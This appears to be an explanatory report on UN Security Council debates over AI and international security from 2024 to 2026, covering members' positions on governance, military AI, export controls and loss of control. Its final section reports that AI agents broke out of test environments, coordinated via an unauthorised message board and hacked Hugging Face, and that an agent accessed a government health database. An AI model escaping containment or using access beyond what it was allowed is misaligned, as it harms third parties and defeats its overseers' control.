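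Morocco made the most far-reaching suggestion for the Council. A senior official, reading his foreign minister's speech, said the Council could consider an approach like that of resolution 1540 to keep AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted that resolution in 2004 because it feared such groups would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution requires every state not to help these groups, to outlaw their attempts to make or acquire such weapons, and to control related materials through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls. States report on their laws and controls to a Council committee.

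Resolution 1540 is an attractive model because it binds all UN members and did not require years of treaty negotiations, but it is hard to apply to AI. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, observed that weapons of mass destruction are difficult to acquire and transfer, while AI "has no physical borders". Export officers can stop a shipment of chemicals more easily than a download, and anyone can already download many capable models. A resolution could still require states to criminalise particular uses of AI or to control specialised chips, but Morocco did not say which capabilities it had in mind. Such a resolution would also mean 15 states making law for all the others, when Russia was already objecting that the Council was too unrepresentative to handle AI.

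Other governments from outside the Council suggested further roles for it. Lithuania's representative proposed targeted sanctions on those who misuse AI to threaten peace, a tool the Council has used for other threats. Burundi's foreign minister wanted an international expert mechanism on the risks of AI to peace and security. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought the Council might have to coordinate the response if an incident involving AI caused a dangerous misunderstanding between states. He argued that deterrence had always assumed a human opponent with inhibitions, and that this assumption would no longer hold if governments handed strategic decisions to machines. Brazil, by contrast, repeated its view from July 2023 that the General Assembly was the right place to make policy on AI.

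### Claims about current wars

The open format also let governments accuse one another over particular conflicts. Malaysia said that Israel was using Gaza as a testing ground for AI-assisted weapons and surveillance. Brazil expressed alarm at reports that AI had helped compile target lists there that might include hundreds of civilians. According to the UN transcript of the last sitting, Israel's representative regretted that some delegations had politicised the debate and argued that military AI can improve compliance with the laws of war, but did not answer the specific allegations about targeting.

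Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said his country's conflict with India earlier in 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous loitering munitions and fast, dual-capable cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area before diving at a target, and a dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Asif concluded from the conflict that AI makes it easier to resort to force, shortens the time for decisions and diplomacy, and blurs the boundaries between cyber, physical and information warfare.

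This was Pakistan's account, and Asif presented no evidence for it. He did not say what the munitions had done without human direction, or what part AI played in the missile strikes. But the danger he described does not depend on who was right about the details. If a missile might be carrying a nuclear warhead, the country under attack has only minutes to judge, and faster systems on either side would leave it less time.

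India was not a Council member in 2025, but it could reply because this was an open debate. Sibi George, an Indian vice-minister, did so on 25 September. Without naming Pakistan, he said that a country in India's neighbourhood had sponsored cross-border terrorism for decades under the protection of nuclear weapons, and that responsible conduct applied to all state policy, not only military AI. He neither confirmed nor disputed Asif's description of the weapons.

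Pakistan asked for the floor again at the end of the last sitting. Its representative, who did not name India either, accused a country of state-sponsored terrorism, unprovoked aggression and "reckless military adventurism", and said that country's record raised concerns about how it would use military AI. The chair then adjourned the meeting. The Council did not adopt a resolution, a presidential statement or any other text on AI during the debate.

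## Where Council members disagreed, and whether it lasted

In both meetings, Russia wanted international rules for AI but did not want the Security Council to make them. The table therefore shows separately whether each of the five permanent members wanted international rules and whether it wanted the Council to make them. The 2024 positions come from the Security Council's official record and the 2025 positions from the United Nations transcript.

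| Member | International governance of AI, 2024 | International governance of AI, 2025 | Role for the Council, 2024 | Role for the Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through shared norms | No centralised control by international bodies | Yes, to help set and enforce norms | None proposed |
| Russia | Yes, with the UN coordinating | Yes, with the UN coordinating | No | No |
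| China | Yes, with the UN as the main channel | Yes, with the UN at the centre | None specified | Yes, "indispensable" |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Supported discussion, proposed no decision | Supported discussion, proposed no decision |
| France | Yes, in a common framework | Yes, in a common framework | Yes, within its existing work | Yes, within its mandate |

### Whether the Council should deal with AI

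Blinken made the most ambitious case for the Council's role in December 2024. He said the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and now had to adapt to AI. He wanted its members to use their collective power to help set, update and "eventually enforce international norms on AI". But the rules he described all came from outside the Council. They included voluntary commitments by American companies, a code of conduct from the Group of Seven, a treaty on AI and human rights, and guidelines for armed forces that nearly 60 governments had accepted. He did not say which norms the Council should enforce, or how.

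President Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in September 2025 that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest", and he preferred cooperation between sovereign states. He also said that American security uses of AI would meet US legal standards, but did not mention international law, which Blinken had mentioned. This sharply reversed the US position in principle, but it did not end any Council programme, because the Biden administration had not asked the Council to decide anything.

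Russia's position hardly changed. In 2024 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit the discussion to the Council. He said the September 2024 summit had already outlined how the UN would handle AI, and that the Council was not part of that structure. He also accused the United States of writing rules for others and then exempting itself, citing world trade and climate policy as examples.

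In 2025 Russia added that a "generic topic" like AI did not fit the Council's mandate. It also said Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might use it to protect their lead in technology. It had the same complaint about the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and asked who would decide which uses of AI counted as responsible. But it asked other members not to mistake this for opposition to the UN as a whole. It wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI, and it welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

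Russia had a point about representation. NATO members held six of the Council's 15 seats in September 2025, although they make up only about a sixth of the UN's membership. But Russia can veto any resolution, so Western members could not have imposed rules on it through a resolution. Countries without a seat have more reason to worry, because they have no veto.

China became more favourable to a Council role in AI. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but did not give the Council a particular role. In 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance and in managing new kinds of security risk "indispensable". He had fairly modest tasks in mind. He supported the Council in exploring how peacekeepers could use AI, and wanted it to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. He still wanted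 broad consensus on general rules, which would require agreement from countries outside the 15-member Council.

The United Kingdom and France wanted the Council involved but asked little of it. In 2024 the British representative said that AI could escalate conflicts, but spent longer on its benefits. Britain was writing a paper for the UN on how peacekeepers might use the technology. In September 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, spoke with more urgency, warning that AI could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation, and could put new chemical and biological weapons within reach of hostile groups. These dangers are clearly within the Council's responsibilities, but Lammy did not propose a decision. France said in 2025 that the Council had a specific role in conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding, as long as its work was consistent with that of other bodies.

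Most elected members also favoured a role for the Council. Mitsotakis went further than France or Britain, saying that the Council "must rise to govern the age of AI".

Russia replied that specialised forums already existed: the Group of Governmental Experts and the UN Disarmament Commission for military AI, and a new UN mechanism on digital security for cyberattacks. These bodies are better placed than the Council to negotiate general rules because many more states take part. But they cannot change a peacekeeping mandate or impose sanctions, so they cannot replace the Council when AI affects a particular conflict.

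### Binding rules for military AI

Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria called for legally binding rules in December 2024, but differed on what they should cover. Ecuador wanted rules on the design and use of lethal autonomous weapons, while Mozambique and Algeria wanted broader rules on military AI. Mozambique's foreign minister also worried that governments might use AI to destabilise regions or undermine other states' sovereignty. Algeria's ambassador said agreement was possible, citing the draft UN convention against cybercrime that negotiators under an Algerian chair had approved that year.

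The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Korea put more emphasis on voluntary principles. Governments can agree on these faster than on a treaty, but can also abandon them without breaking the law. Malta and Japan wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to continue its work on autonomous weapons.

Russia considered it premature even to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI, noting that the Group had not yet agreed on basic terms. The lack of agreed terms is a real obstacle, because a treaty banning a type of weapon has to define it. But the Group works by consensus, so a government that opposes new rules can prolong the disagreement and then cite it as a reason to wait.

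The vote on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee also suggests that Russia objected to more than the choice of forum. The committee approved the Dutch and Korean draft in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia voted against it, although it could not complain of Western overrepresentation in that committee. The draft did not create binding rules, so the large majority showed wide support for discussing military AI, but not necessarily for a treaty.

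By September 2025 several members were more specific about what they wanted to prohibit. Pakistan called for a ban on military applications without meaningful human control. China wanted to prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human intervention", a phrase that might not cover weapons under only nominal human control. France supported a future international instrument on autonomous weapons. Kratsios did not mention a treaty, and Mitsotakis argued that responsible countries also had to invest in military AI for defence because hostile states were already racing ahead.

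France also told the Council that the Group's work "must continue beyond 2026", which suggests that France did not expect governments to meet Guterres's target of a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of that year.

The members came closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Blinken and Fu both told the Council that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the previous month that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment between two governments, and neither the American nor the Chinese speaker repeated it in September 2025.

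### Access to technology

Russia and China argued that the United States called for open markets but closed them in practice. Nebenzia quoted the US-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". He said that on 11 December, eight days before the briefing, the US Commerce Department had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies. One was NtechLab, a facial-recognition company that he said had beaten a Google team in an American university's competition.

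Neither Nebenzia nor Blinken told the Council why Washington had listed the companies. Blinken had told the same meeting that repressive governments were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents, but he did not mention the blacklist or export controls.

China made a similar complaint in both years. Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers" based on ideology and said they harmed developing countries in particular. Ma told the 2025 debate that governments should not stretch the concept of national security to justify technological barriers. Neither speaker addressed the main security argument for export controls, which is that a chip or model sold for civilian use might also help an army.

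African members worried more about capacity and dependence than about American restrictions. Algeria's foreign minister said in 2025 that internet coverage in Africa was 38%, compared with over 68% worldwide, and that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had the necessary technology regulations. Removing export controls would not fix either problem. Sierra Leone's foreign minister worried that a few countries and companies would hold too much power over everyone else.

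The large powers competed to offer help. Blinken described training and local datasets that the US was supporting with technology companies. Russia announced an AI network for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In 2025 China promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, while Kratsios promoted exports of complete packages of American AI technology, which he said would let partners build "sovereign" AI systems. But countries that rely on another country's chips and software may find it hard to act independently, whether the technology is American, Chinese or Russian.

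### Loss of human control

In both meetings, Korea raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Its ambassador said in 2024 that future threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people who abused it. In 2025, Lee warned of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks if AI escaped human control. Lammy said that superintelligence was "on the horizon", but the dangers he described came mainly from misuse and mistakes.

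On existential risk, Russia sounded closer to Bengio than to the United States. It said in the 2025 debate that racing to develop a poorly understood technology without enough effort to make it safe could pose an existential risk to humanity. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, dismissed "so-called existential risk" as one of several "ideological fixations" that threatened progress. He did not respond to Bengio's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe is worth preparing for.

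A government's position in this dispute did not determine its position on the Council's role. Russia took the risk seriously but did not want the Council to handle it. The Biden administration wanted a strong Council role even though Blinken's examples in 2024 were about cyberattacks, surveillance and malfunctioning weapons. Convincing governments that AI is dangerous would therefore not be enough to make them agree on which body should act.

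### The Council's record by September 2026

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its Council term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with France, Denmark and Greece. The statement acknowledged both the technology's potential and the risks of irresponsible use, according to *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* by the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation. The four countries did not speak for the Council, and France was the only permanent member among them.

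A study by Security Council Report (March 2026) concluded that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose" and recommended a working group that would include people outside government. The Council held an informal dialogue on 2 September about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

A week later, New York University published a study of the Council's record, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. It found that the Council had debated AI repeatedly but had not created a systematic way to use the expertise that other UN bodies were building. The study identified five gaps:

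- The Council had no regular access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
- Members did not consistently consider AI when they discussed particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggled to establish who was responsible for harm involving AI.
- The Council had done little to work out when AI might amount to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. Such a finding is what allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force.
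- The Council lagged behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The Center on International Cooperation also judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a new body or agenda item on AI. It recommended using existing tools, including regular briefings and closer attention to AI in country discussions. The proposal is realistic because Slovenia had asked for both in 2025, but the Council would still be unable to act against a permanent member that misused AI.

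### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing on AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

The risk was less hypothetical than a year earlier. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. These incidents show that developers can lose control of agents for long enough to harm others, though not that AI is about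 to escape human control permanently.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the heads of the two companies involved in the July attack, briefed the Council, Altman in person and Delangue by video. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also appeared by video, and Bengio returned, this time as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. All four warned that rapid progress was creating risks, whereas LeCun had offered reassurances in December 2024.

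Altman said companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He and Bengio both wanted an international system for reporting AI incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to assess the most advanced systems. Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing would let governments stop a developer in advance, while incident reports mostly help them learn from failures.

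The permanent members had moved much less than the experts. The fullest comparison of their speeches is *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI should not develop faster than people can understand and control its risks, and he wanted governments to write common rules within the UN. France also gave a more specific reason for involving the Council than in 2025, arguing that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

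The British foreign secretary called for safe AI, more openness from companies and better preparation for accidents, and said countries would gain the full benefits only with regulation. Fu called for international solidarity and equal attention to development and security.

Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador gave priority to human control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. He said that international talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

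The United States therefore still objected to global governance, and France and Britain still supported international rules. Russia still wanted governments to reach agreements by consensus. 尚 and 谭 do not mention whether Russia repeated its objection to the Council as a forum, and they report no decision by the Council.

Around the same time, however, the United States reached a narrow deal on AI incidents with China, its main rival, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The two countries made the deal outside the Council.
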